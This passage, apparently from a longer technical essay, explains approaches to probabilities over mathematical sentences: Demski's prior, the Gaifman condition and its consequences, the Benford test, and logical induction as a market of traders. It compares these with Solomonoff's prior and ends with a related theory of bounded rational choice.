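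The convergence theorem can't settle such questions, because the limit would be the same if we replaced the first billion estimates with arbitrary numbers. To defend the temporary probabilities, we need standards for the sequence of estimates as well as for its limit, and *Inductive Coherence* takes up this problem. Another option is to make the consistency check easier. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a variant by Sam Eisenstat that discards a sentence only if Boolean logic alone shows that it contradicts the earlier ones. A truth table can check this, but the process keeps many sentences that arithmetic refutes.

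### Comparison with Solomonoff's prior

In his 2009 mailing-list post, Demski asked whether a prior over logical theories would be equivalent to Solomonoff's, but did not know the answer. The 2012 paper makes the comparison by describing bit sequences in logic. One symbol stands for the whole sequence, and two others mean "put a 0 in front" and "put a 1 in front". A single sentence can then state that the sequence begins with 0011, and we can compare that sentence's probability with the probability a sequence prior gives to the string 0011.

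Demski conjectures that the resulting prior and M′₂ exponentially dominate each other. M′₂ is the variant of M whose programs can print bits in any order but no longer count if they contradict themselves. Exponential dominance is weaker than ordinary dominance, because it only requires one prior to be at least a fixed fraction of some fixed power of the other.

One direction seems straightforward, because a machine can read its random input as a series of sentences and print every bit that follows from them. If the sentences are inconsistent, the machine eventually prints contradictory bits and is disqualified, just as Demski's process rejects inconsistent theories. In the other direction, first-order logic can describe what any program does, but the description may need several bits for every bit of the program.

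Suppose it needs three. A 100-bit program with weight 2^(−100) in M′₂ would have weight about 2^(−300) in Demski's prior. By the product argument from the first section, the correct bit could get a probability of one half or less up to 300 times instead of 100. This bound is worse but still finite. Demski leaves the equivalence as a conjecture because neither half of the argument is a full proof.

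### When 90% of cases doesn't mean a probability of 0.9

Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes a problem that Paul Christiano noticed. Let φ(n) be the sentence that n has a certain property, which no axiom mentions. If the grammar draws φ(n) and its negation equally often, each φ(n) has a probability of 0.5. If we then learn only that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have the property, it seems that the probability of φ(n) should rise to 0.9 for each of these numbers.

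Suppose the process has already accepted the 90% statement when it begins to draw the sentences φ(n). It can choose freely between φ(n) and its negation until it has used up the 10^99 exceptions, which takes about 2 × 10^99 choices. After that, it must count the other 8 × 10^99 sentences as true. If it settled the sentences in random order, each sentence would have a 20% chance of being among the free choices, and its probability of being counted as true would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9.

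But the process usually draws short sentences first, so numbers with short descriptions are nearly always among the free choices, and Hahn estimates that they keep a probability of about 0.5. These numbers need not be small. One of his examples is the last 100 digits of the integer part of π times an enormous power of 7. The prior would give high probability to the claim that such numbers are unusually likely to be exceptions, although the property has nothing to do with how we describe numbers.

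Starting with the 90% statement is arguably different from conditioning on it, which would mean drawing complete theories first and then discarding those in which the statement is false. To test whether conditioning helps, take three unrelated sentences A, B and C, and let Q be the statement that exactly one of them is true. The probabilities after conditioning on Q depend on when the process settles Q.

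| Order in which the process settles the sentences | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, Q | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, Q, B, C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Q, A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the first row, all eight combinations of A, B and C are equally likely, and three of them make Q true. In the second row, the process chooses freely first for A and then for Q, so learning Q doesn't change the probability of A. Proper conditioning therefore gives equal probabilities only if the process settles Q late. The 90% statement is much shorter than most of the 10^100 sentences it describes, so the process will probably settle it early.

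A better reply is that the calculation leaves out general laws. The process might draw the sentence "φ(n) holds exactly when n is not divisible by 10", which is short and agrees with the 90% statement. Learning the statement makes this law more probable by ruling out most of the alternatives. Other laws determine only the probability of φ(n), which is 7/8 if, for example, φ(n) holds whenever n has at least one of three other, unexplained properties. Such laws could raise many of the probabilities above 0.5, but nothing in the construction makes them equal to 0.9.

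The workshop that produced Hahn's note wanted a good prior to handle this case correctly and to meet three other conditions:

- A program should be able to compute it for any finite set of sentences and quickly approximate the effect of a new axiom.
- As the set of sentences grows, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which we add them.
- Any sentence of length l that logic doesn't rule out should have a probability of at least 2^(−l).

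Hahn finds that Demski's prior meets the last two but may be hard to compute quickly. The note also suggests some repairs, and the one Hahn considers most promising changes the evidence. We would learn that a sentence drawn at random, with short sentences more likely to be drawn, is true with probability 90%, instead of learning that 90% of the sentences are true. Short sentences would then count heavily in the statistic, but the language would need a way to refer to the probabilities with which sentences are drawn.

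Drawing all sentences with equal probability would also remove the bias towards short ones, but it works only for a finite set of sentences and gives up the preference for simple theories that motivated the prior.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

A later variant feeds coin flips to a universal machine and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds all of it. Otherwise, it discards the list and draws again. An advantage of this variant is that PA gets a positive probability even if the process starts with an empty theory, because a single short program can print all of PA's infinitely many axioms.

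As *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes, both versions need a halting oracle to run exactly as defined. One approximation of the new version takes 2^t random inputs at stage t and runs the machine for 2^t steps on each. It then checks each list for contradictions, with a step limit equal to a tower of t twos. At stage 5, it runs the machine on 32 inputs for 32 steps each, then checks each list for up to 2^65536 steps.

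The biased-coin argument from the section on updating suggests that this variant predicts data less well than M does, even though it draws programs. After 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, programs that predicted every flip with the right probabilities keep only about 2^(−881) of their weight.

Programs that make their first prediction at this point must specify where to start, which takes about 10 bits for the number 1,000 and another 7 to mark where that number ends. They therefore keep about 2^(−17) of their weight, up to a constant factor, and outweigh the programs that have already made predictions by a factor of about 2^864.

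Later draws don't fix this, because they come from the same distribution and only fill in what the first draw left open. The argument is only a sketch, with an acknowledged gap for programs that predict some flips and skip others. Such programs seem unlikely to fix the prior, since a group of programs can eliminate its bad predictors only by making predictions, and the group loses weight with each prediction.

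### Learning general statements from their instances

"PA is consistent" means that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. If PA is consistent, it proves every instance of this general statement, because a program can check any particular number. All the instances have probability one in Demski's prior from the start, but the general statement doesn't, because its negation is also consistent with PA. The negation holds in models that contain extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers, one of which meets the formal definition of an encoded proof of 0 = 1.

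The same thing can happen with a property we have to observe. Suppose the prior gives 0.2 to "every number has the property" and 0.1 to theories in which each of 0, 1, 2 and so on has it but some extra element doesn't. However many instances we see, the probability of the general statement can't rise above 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. Demski accepts that this is undesirable in some applications, though it fits the meaning of first-order logic, which can't express that there are no extra elements.

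The *Gaifman condition* removes the difficulty by requiring

P(for every n, φ(n)) = the limit of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)) as n grows.

With this condition, the 0.1 in the example would have to be zero. If a general statement has a prior probability of 0.2, the probability that its first n instances are all true falls towards 0.2, so the probability of the statement given those instances rises towards 0.2/0.2 = 1. The same holds for any positive prior probability.

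A statement that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, therefore combine the Gaifman condition with a requirement based on a principle of the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. He held that an event of probability zero, if singled out in advance, will not happen. Every possible event should therefore have a positive probability. The strong form of the requirement demands this for every sentence that is true in some model.

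The strong form conflicts with the Gaifman condition. The negation of "PA is consistent" is true in some model of PA, so the strong form requires it to have positive probability. But every instance of "PA is consistent" has probability one, so the Gaifman condition gives the general statement probability one and its negation probability zero.

Hutter and colleagues show that a probability assignment can satisfy both the condition and a weaker version of the requirement, which covers only sentences that are true in a model without unnameable extra elements. We can get one by listing all the sentences that have such a model, choosing one model for each, and giving the nth model a weight of 2^(−n).

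### What the Gaifman condition does to arithmetic

For arithmetic, the condition removes the uncertainty we wanted to represent. Mercier and colleagues prove that if every theorem of PA has probability one and the Gaifman condition holds, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability one and every false sentence has probability zero. The proof works up through sentences of increasing complexity:

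1. PA proves or refutes every sentence that a finite computation can settle, so these have the right values.
2. If all the instances of a general statement have probability one, so does any finite number of them together, and by the Gaifman condition so does the statement. If one instance has probability zero, so does the statement.
3. A sentence that begins with "there is a number" is the negation of a general statement, so its value is also right. We can now repeat the argument for sentences with one more alternation between "for every" and "there is".

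"PA is consistent" then gets probability one if it is true, just like "91 is composite". By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so it isn't limit-computable, even with a halting oracle.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, treat arithmetic as certain. Their possible worlds all contain the same natural numbers and differ only in empirical facts, such as whether the 13th coin toss lands heads. They call a prior computable if a program can compute its values for simple combinations of such facts. Those values determine all the others. They also prove that making such a prior less dogmatic, meaning that it rules out fewer consistent sentences, requires making it harder to define.

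This is a reasonable way to study learning from experiments while taking mathematics as certain. Mercier and colleagues object that the definition of a computable prior leaves out the mathematical sentences that made the language worth using. They also show that dropping the Gaifman condition from the axioms isn't enough to allow uncertainty about the consistency of PA, because the condition follows from the other axioms as long as every world contains only the ordinary numbers. To be uncertain, we have to allow worlds with extra elements.

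### A compromise and its price

We could apply the condition only to general statements whose instances a program can check. These include the consistency of PA and of any other theory whose axioms a program can list. Under such a prior, the probability of each true statement of this kind would approach 1 as we conditioned on more of its instances, and we might hope to approximate the prior.

MIRI's *New report* (2014) announces a theorem that limits this hope. Will Sawin and Demski wrote it up after a workshop in July 2013. If an approximable prior meets some plausible coherence conditions, and its probabilities for all true statements of this kind converge to 1, then it must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true sentences of the next level of complexity. These sentences have the form "for every number there is a number such that …". "π contains infinitely many 7s" is an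 example, because it means that for every position there is a 7 further along.

A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let P be a coherent prior that gives probability one to every true general statement with checkable instances, and let P_s be a program's estimate of P at stage s. Let Z be the sentence "for every k ≥ 1, there is a stage s after k at which P_s(Z) is below 1/k".

Suppose Z is false. Then for some k, the estimates for Z stay at 1/k or above at every stage after k. This is a true general statement with checkable instances, so it has probability one. It implies that Z is false, so P(Z) is zero. But estimates that stay at 1/k or above can't converge to zero, so Z must be true. The estimates therefore keep falling below 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Since they converge, their limit is zero, so the prior assigns probability zero to Z even though Z is true.

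The situation is even worse for priors that are fully coherent and include PA, because no limit-computable one can be certain of all these general statements. Suppose one were, and let Y be the sentence "the estimates for Y settle below 2/3 at an earlier stage than they settle above 1/3", where settling means staying there forever. Since the estimates converge, they settle in at least one of these ways. If they settle below 2/3 first, the claim that they stay there is a general statement with checkable instances, so it has probability one, and finitely many computations show that they didn't settle above 1/3 earlier. Together these facts imply Y, so P(Y) is one, which is impossible because the estimates converge to P(Y) and stay below 2/3. Otherwise, the same reasoning implies the negation of Y, so P(Y) is zero even though the estimates stay above 1/3, which is also impossible.

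If P(Y) is one, the estimates never settle below 2/3, so Y is false and the same facts give it probability zero. If P(Y) is zero, the estimates settle below 2/3 and never settle above 1/3, so Y is true and has probability one. Both cases are contradictory, so no such prior exists. The compromise can work only if we also give up part of coherence, for example by leaving some complicated sentences without a definite probability.

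We can still make any one of these statements certain by adding it to the axioms. But if we add "PA is consistent", the new theory has the same problem, because it can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

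## Letting probabilities change as proofs are found

A coherent prior that assigns probability 1 to PA must assign probability 0 or 1 to any claim about a particular digit of π, so any uncertainty about the digit has to come from the estimates we make while approximating the prior. Demski's sampling procedure produces such estimates but gives us little reason to trust them. We can set standards for how probabilities should change from day to day as we find proofs, instead of looking for the right fixed prior.

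### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a minimum standard for any quick method of giving probabilities to sentences. The standard concerns the first digits of numbers written 3↑ⁿ3, where n is the number of arrows. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 3³ = 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. With three, the number is a power tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit.

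Every number 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3, and powers of 3 follow *Benford's law*, which says that a proportion log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of them begin with the digit d. For a leading 1 this is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1, starting with 19,683 and 177,147. Someone who can't compute the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 should therefore give a leading 1 a probability of log₁₀ 2. A program passes the *Benford test* if the probability it gives to "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows, while its running time stays within a limit fixed in advance.

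A program could pass by having the number 0.30103 built in, so there is also a generalised test. It uses *irreducible patterns*, which are sets of sentences that look like flips of a biased coin to any fast program. The sentences must all be provable or refutable, and a fast program must be able to recognise them. Suppose another fast program, k bits long, selects some of them. Among the first m it selects, the proportion of theorems must differ from a fixed number p by less than

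c · k · √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant. Real coin flips satisfy this condition with probability one, and they would violate any condition whose margin shrank faster. To pass the generalised test, a program's probabilities must approach p on every irreducible pattern.

The 2015 algorithm passes by comparing reference classes. To find a probability for sentence number N, it tries the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It tests each candidate P against every short program Y that accepts N, since Y might pick out a class of similar sentences whose frequency of truth is different. For each Y, it looks for a program X that also accepts N and supports P. The penalty for X is the larger of two numbers. One is the length of X in bits, and the other is

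|F − P| · √Q / (length of Y · √(log log Q)),

where Q is the number of sentences accepted by both programs that a time-limited proof search has settled, and F is the proportion of these that are theorems. The algorithm chooses the P for which the worst Y has the lowest penalty.

To see why this works, suppose N belongs to an irreducible pattern and Z is the program that recognises the pattern. If P is close to p, choosing X = Z keeps the penalty below a fixed constant for every Y. If P is far from p, choosing Y = Z makes the penalty large for every X. A short X shares many settled sentences with Z, and about a proportion p of them are theorems, so the second number grows roughly like √Q. A long X is penalised heavily for its length.

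This proves that the algorithm passes the generalised test. The algorithm passes the original test only if the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern, which is plausible but unproved. It wasn't clear whether the algorithm's probabilities converge on an undecidable sentence ψ and its equivalents "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on. The paper ends with the question of whether any program can both pass the generalised test and converge to coherent probabilities.

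### A market in sentences

*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, achieves both aims in a slightly different setting. It treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, a program called the *market* gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 0.1.

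A *deductive process* lists theorems day by day. For PA, the list on day n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

A *trader* is a program that writes a set of buying and selling rules each day. Traders must be efficient, meaning their running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The rules can use all prices up to and including today's, but the number of shares bought or sold must change continuously with the prices. For example, one trader compares the prices of A and "not not A" each day, then buys the cheaper one and sells the other in amounts equal to the price difference.

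We can't know what a share is worth until somebody proves or refutes the sentence, so we value a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*, meaning every way of assigning true or false to sentences that obeys the Boolean rules and agrees with the theorems released so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

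Suppose the market always charges 78 cents for "91 is composite", and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 50, the trader has already spent $38.22 on 49 shares, which would be worthless in a world where 91 is prime. From day 50 on, no such world is plausible, so each share is certain to be worth a dollar. The trader gains 22 cents a day forever, which means the market is not a logical inductor.

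A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and its negation costs 30 cents, even a trader with no opinion about PA can buy both for 50 cents, and together they are worth a dollar in every plausible world.

Like Hacking's proposal, logical induction weakens the usual Dutch book argument. Losses count only if an efficient program could cause them and they add up without limit.

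### Setting prices that no trader can beat

The market has to choose prices that defeat the traders' rules, but what the traders do depends on those prices. This could be impossible if the rules weren't continuous. For example, a trader could buy a share of the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sell one. The sentence would be true whenever the trader buys and false whenever it sells, so the trader would profit at any price. A continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between.

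The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has three parts:

1. It limits each trader's budget. For a budget of b dollars, it scales down the trader's orders so that the total loss can't exceed b in any plausible world.
2. It combines the traders into a single fund. A program can list all efficient traders, and on day n the fund includes the first n of them. It includes a copy of the kth trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weight 2^(−k−b).
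3. It finds prices at which the fund gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, in any world.

The third part relies on a fixed-point theorem. Suppose the fund trades only one sentence and buys 2 · (0.3 − p) shares at price p. At 30 cents, it buys nothing. If it instead buys 1.2 − p shares, it still buys 0.2 shares at a price of a dollar, but it can't profit from them.

When there are many sentences, we adjust every price at once by adding the number of shares the fund buys, or subtracting the number it sells, and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. Since this adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the fund buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries fractions as prices until it finds some close enough to these.

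Over all days, the fund gains less than one dollar. The copies of traders in the fund can lose at most two dollars in total, because their weighted budgets add up to two. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of that trader's copies would too, and the fund would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. The fund's gains would then also be unlimited, which contradicts the one-dollar limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

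### What happens to the three statements

Every price converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share and sell it for at least 20 cents more. The limits are also coherent, because any lasting violation of the probability axioms would give traders a steady profit. Like the other coherent assignments, the limits correspond to a probability measure on the completions of PA.

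| Statement | Before a proof or refutation appears | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 is composite | No guarantee | 1 |
| The 10^100th digit of π is 7 | Perhaps about 0.1 | 1 or 0 |
| PA is consistent | Neither ever appears | Strictly between 0 and 1 |

The limit for "91 is composite" isn't impressive, because a market that waited for a proof and then set the price to one would reach it too. Logical inductors have the advantage that they can give theorems high prices before proofs are found. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one, however long the proofs are. For instance, the nth theorem might be that a certain very slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n. If shares in these theorems kept selling for 90 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and buy another. Garrabrant and colleagues compare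 this to how G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The statement about our digit of π belongs to the sequence "the 10ⁿth decimal digit of π is 7". Every known method of computing the nth of these digits takes at least about 10ⁿ steps, which is more than any trader has time for on day n. Suppose the sequence is *pseudorandom*, meaning that in the long run about a tenth of the statements are true, both in the whole sequence and in any infinite selection a trader could pick with an efficient rule. The price of the nth statement on day n then approaches 10 cents. If it kept returning to 8 cents, a trader could buy at that price and gain two cents per share on average.

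The prices for the ten possible values of the same digit also add up to nearly one dollar. When we updated the universal prior on theorems, the ten probabilities added up to five. If those were prices, a trader could sell one share of each for five dollars in total and eventually owe one dollar.

But these results only describe what happens as n grows, so they don't determine the price of the 100th statement on day 100. We could set every price to zero on day 23, because changing all the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor. If the market has learned the pattern early enough, the price of our statement may stay near 10 cents for a long time before it moves to one dollar or zero.

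Prices are calibrated in a similar long-run sense. If infinitely many sentences in an efficiently listed sequence of decidable sentences are priced at about 80 cents, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The proportion might not converge if, for example, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is entirely true or entirely false depending on whether a different distant digit of π is even. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each of these sentences, but the proportion that are true will keep swinging between high and low values.

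If PA is sound, the deductive process never releases "PA is consistent" or its negation. Suppose the price of the consistency statement fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25, another for less than 12.5 and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. A world in which PA is consistent would remain plausible, and the shares would be worth an unlimited amount there. The limiting price is therefore above zero and, by a similar argument with selling, below one. Its exact value depends on details such as the order of the traders, so again it doesn't measure the evidence.

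Finite versions of the statement behave differently. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches one. Pricing every theory as consistent until somebody finds a contradiction would give the same result, but the prices of theories whose shortest contradiction is very long would stay wrong for a long time. A logical inductor avoids this error, since for any efficiently listed sequence of inconsistent theories, its price on day n for the nth theory's consistency approaches zero.

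### Comparison with Solomonoff's prior

Logical induction resembles Solomonoff's method because both combine all programs of a certain kind and give each a fixed initial weight. But a hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict every bit, whereas the programs in logical induction, called traders, can bet on one part of mathematics without betting on the rest.

This avoids the problem that Garrabrant and cousin_it discussed, in which a hypothesis that predicts the odd bits well gains enough weight to keep distorting predictions of the even ones. Suppose the bits are the truth values of sentences and the even-numbered ones are all theorems. If shares in those theorems kept selling for 67 cents, a trader could make 33 cents on each one without having any view about the odd-numbered sentences, so the bad prices couldn't last, however well another program predicted the odd ones.

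To compare the limiting prices with M, we need sentences that can stand for arbitrary bits. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language. Each can be true or false, and there are no axioms about them. For a string x, let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the sentence stating that these symbols begin with the truth values in x. For example, P∞(011) is the limiting price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". P∞ defines a true measure on bit sequences.

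They prove that P∞ dominates M, so there is a positive constant C such that P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every string x. The proof assumes the opposite and constructs traders that would exploit the market:

1. For each k, a trader with one dollar approximates M from below. Whenever the price of a string is less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the current estimate of M for that string, it buys shares in the string.
2. Every dollar it spends buys shares with an average payout of at least 2(k + 1) dollars, if we take the average using M. If P∞ doesn't dominate M, the trader keeps finding such bargains until the average payout of its holdings reaches k + 1 dollars.
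3. On at least one bit sequence, the payout is at least as large as the average. No axiom mentions the new symbols, so a world with this sequence always remains plausible. In that world, the trader has gained at least k dollars.
4. We can combine traders of this kind, with 1/2 of a dollar going to the one with k = 4, 1/4 to k = 16, 1/8 to k = 64 and so on. Their possible gains are 2, 4, 8 dollars and so on, while their total losses can't exceed one dollar.

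The combined trader would exploit the market, which is impossible.

M, however, doesn't dominate P∞. Consider the infinite list of sentences "b₁ is true exactly when the first sentence of arithmetic is true", "b₂ is true exactly when the second is true" and so on. The list is consistent with PA, and a program can write it out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any list with these two properties, the limiting probability that all its sentences are true is some positive ε. Their proof uses traders similar to the one that keeps the price of "PA is consistent" above zero.

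When the list is true, the new symbols form the truth sequence of a completion of PA, because the limiting prices give the completions probability one. P∞ therefore gives the live strings of each length, which are the beginnings of completions, a total probability of at least ε. If M dominated P∞, M would give them at least a fixed fraction of ε at every length. But as we saw, M's total for the live strings approaches zero. (Garrabrant and colleagues' own proof uses what are, in effect, the total extensions of u instead of the completions.)

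P∞ is therefore at least as good as M for predicting ordinary data, up to a constant, and can do better on data that depend on arithmetic. But P∞ is harder to compute. We can approximate M from below, whereas P∞ is only limit-computable. P∞ can't be lower semicomputable, because M would then dominate it.

The result also lets us start without the axioms of PA and add them later. If we condition the prices on one more axiom each day, in an efficiently listed order, we get a logical inductor for PA. This works because the probability that all the axioms are true has a positive limit. M's probability for a growing set of axioms, by contrast, approaches zero.

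### The price of these guarantees

The prices on any given day can be incoherent. On day 17, the market might charge 12 cents for "A and B" but one cent for B. Dividing the first price by the second would give A a conditional probability of 1,200% given B, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 100%.

We also can't calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any ε > 0 and calculate a day after which the sentence's price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether PA proves a sentence A by searching in parallel for a proof of A and for an ε where A's price is 1 − ε or lower on some day after the calculated one. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below one, so the second succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA,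 so no program can calculate the waiting time.

The algorithm is also far too slow to run. It finds its prices by trying one set after another and checking each against every way of assigning truth values to the sentences the fund trades. The number of assignments doubles with each additional sentence. The method has no way to save time by concentrating its computation on a sentence we care about, such as a claim about the 10^100th digit of π.

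*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also points out that logical induction describes things a reasoner with limited computing power can do, but gives no upper bound on what such a reasoner can achieve and no usable estimate of how much computation a task requires. We therefore can't use it to work out how good a probability for the digit could be after a year's work on a particular computer.

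### What goes wrong with an ordinary prior

Logical induction is very impractical, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that keeping an ordinary Bayesian prior and updating it on each new proof doesn't work as an alternative. No computable probability distribution can be consistent with a theory as rich as PA. A computable prior must therefore conflict with some of PA's consequences, and it doesn't contain "a single correct hypothesis". As we condition it on more true mathematical statements, they say, its probabilities swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable values.

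They compare probability to a pair of scales and logic to a growing tree. Each possible world is a weight on the scales, and an observation removes some of them. To know which weights to remove, we have to know what each hypothesis implies, but the tree of implications never stops growing. We could put weights on both sides until a proof rules one out, but they think this also leads to endless oscillation.

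The first part of the argument is correct because any computable measure gives the completions of PA probability zero. It follows that the probabilities of successive theorems, each conditional on the earlier ones, multiply to zero. This can happen even while the predictions keep improving, so it doesn't show that the probabilities must swing wildly. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the probability of any fixed sentence converges, except on a set of data sequences to which the prior gives probability zero. The theorems of PA fall into such a set, so convergence isn't guaranteed, though it might still happen. Oscillation is also possible, as in cousin_it's half-and-half mixture, which alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the conditional probabilities "may misbehave".

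One reply is that a hypothesis doesn't have to decide every sentence. If PA is consistent, the program in Demski's prior M′₁ that searches for proofs and leaves undecidable sentences blank never loses its weight. M′₁ can't be computed, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim about computable priors, but it shows that much of the trouble comes from requiring every hypothesis to decide every sentence. Traders don't have to do this either. Demski and Garrabrant themselves accept that updating might work if we restrict the subject matter and choose a sensible prior for it.

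They suggest logical induction as one answer to the general problem and call it "an early attempt". Logical induction drops the requirement that each day's probabilities come from conditioning the previous day's. A new theorem changes which worlds are plausible, and the algorithm then computes new probabilities.

### Choosing actions as well as probabilities

Logical inductors assign probabilities but don't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory of choice for agents that are not logically omniscient. In this theory, hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and must follow those whose recommended actions yield the high rewards promised.

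For example, suppose an agent must choose every day between 20 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if a new, hard-to-compute digit of π is 7. One hypothesis is that the agent should choose the ticket and will earn an average of 50 cents a day. When the agent tests this, the tickets pay only about 10 cents on average, so the prediction is wrong. Another hypothesis is that the agent should take the sure option and will earn 20 cents, which is correct. The agent can learn to take the 20 cents without assigning a probability to any digit.

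The theory also covers agents that have to predict one another, such as players in a game. Logical omniscience can lead to contradictions here, because each agent's environment contains a description of the agent itself. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* (a result about which patterns of play can persist in repeated games) that describes which strategies such agents can converge to when they play against one another.
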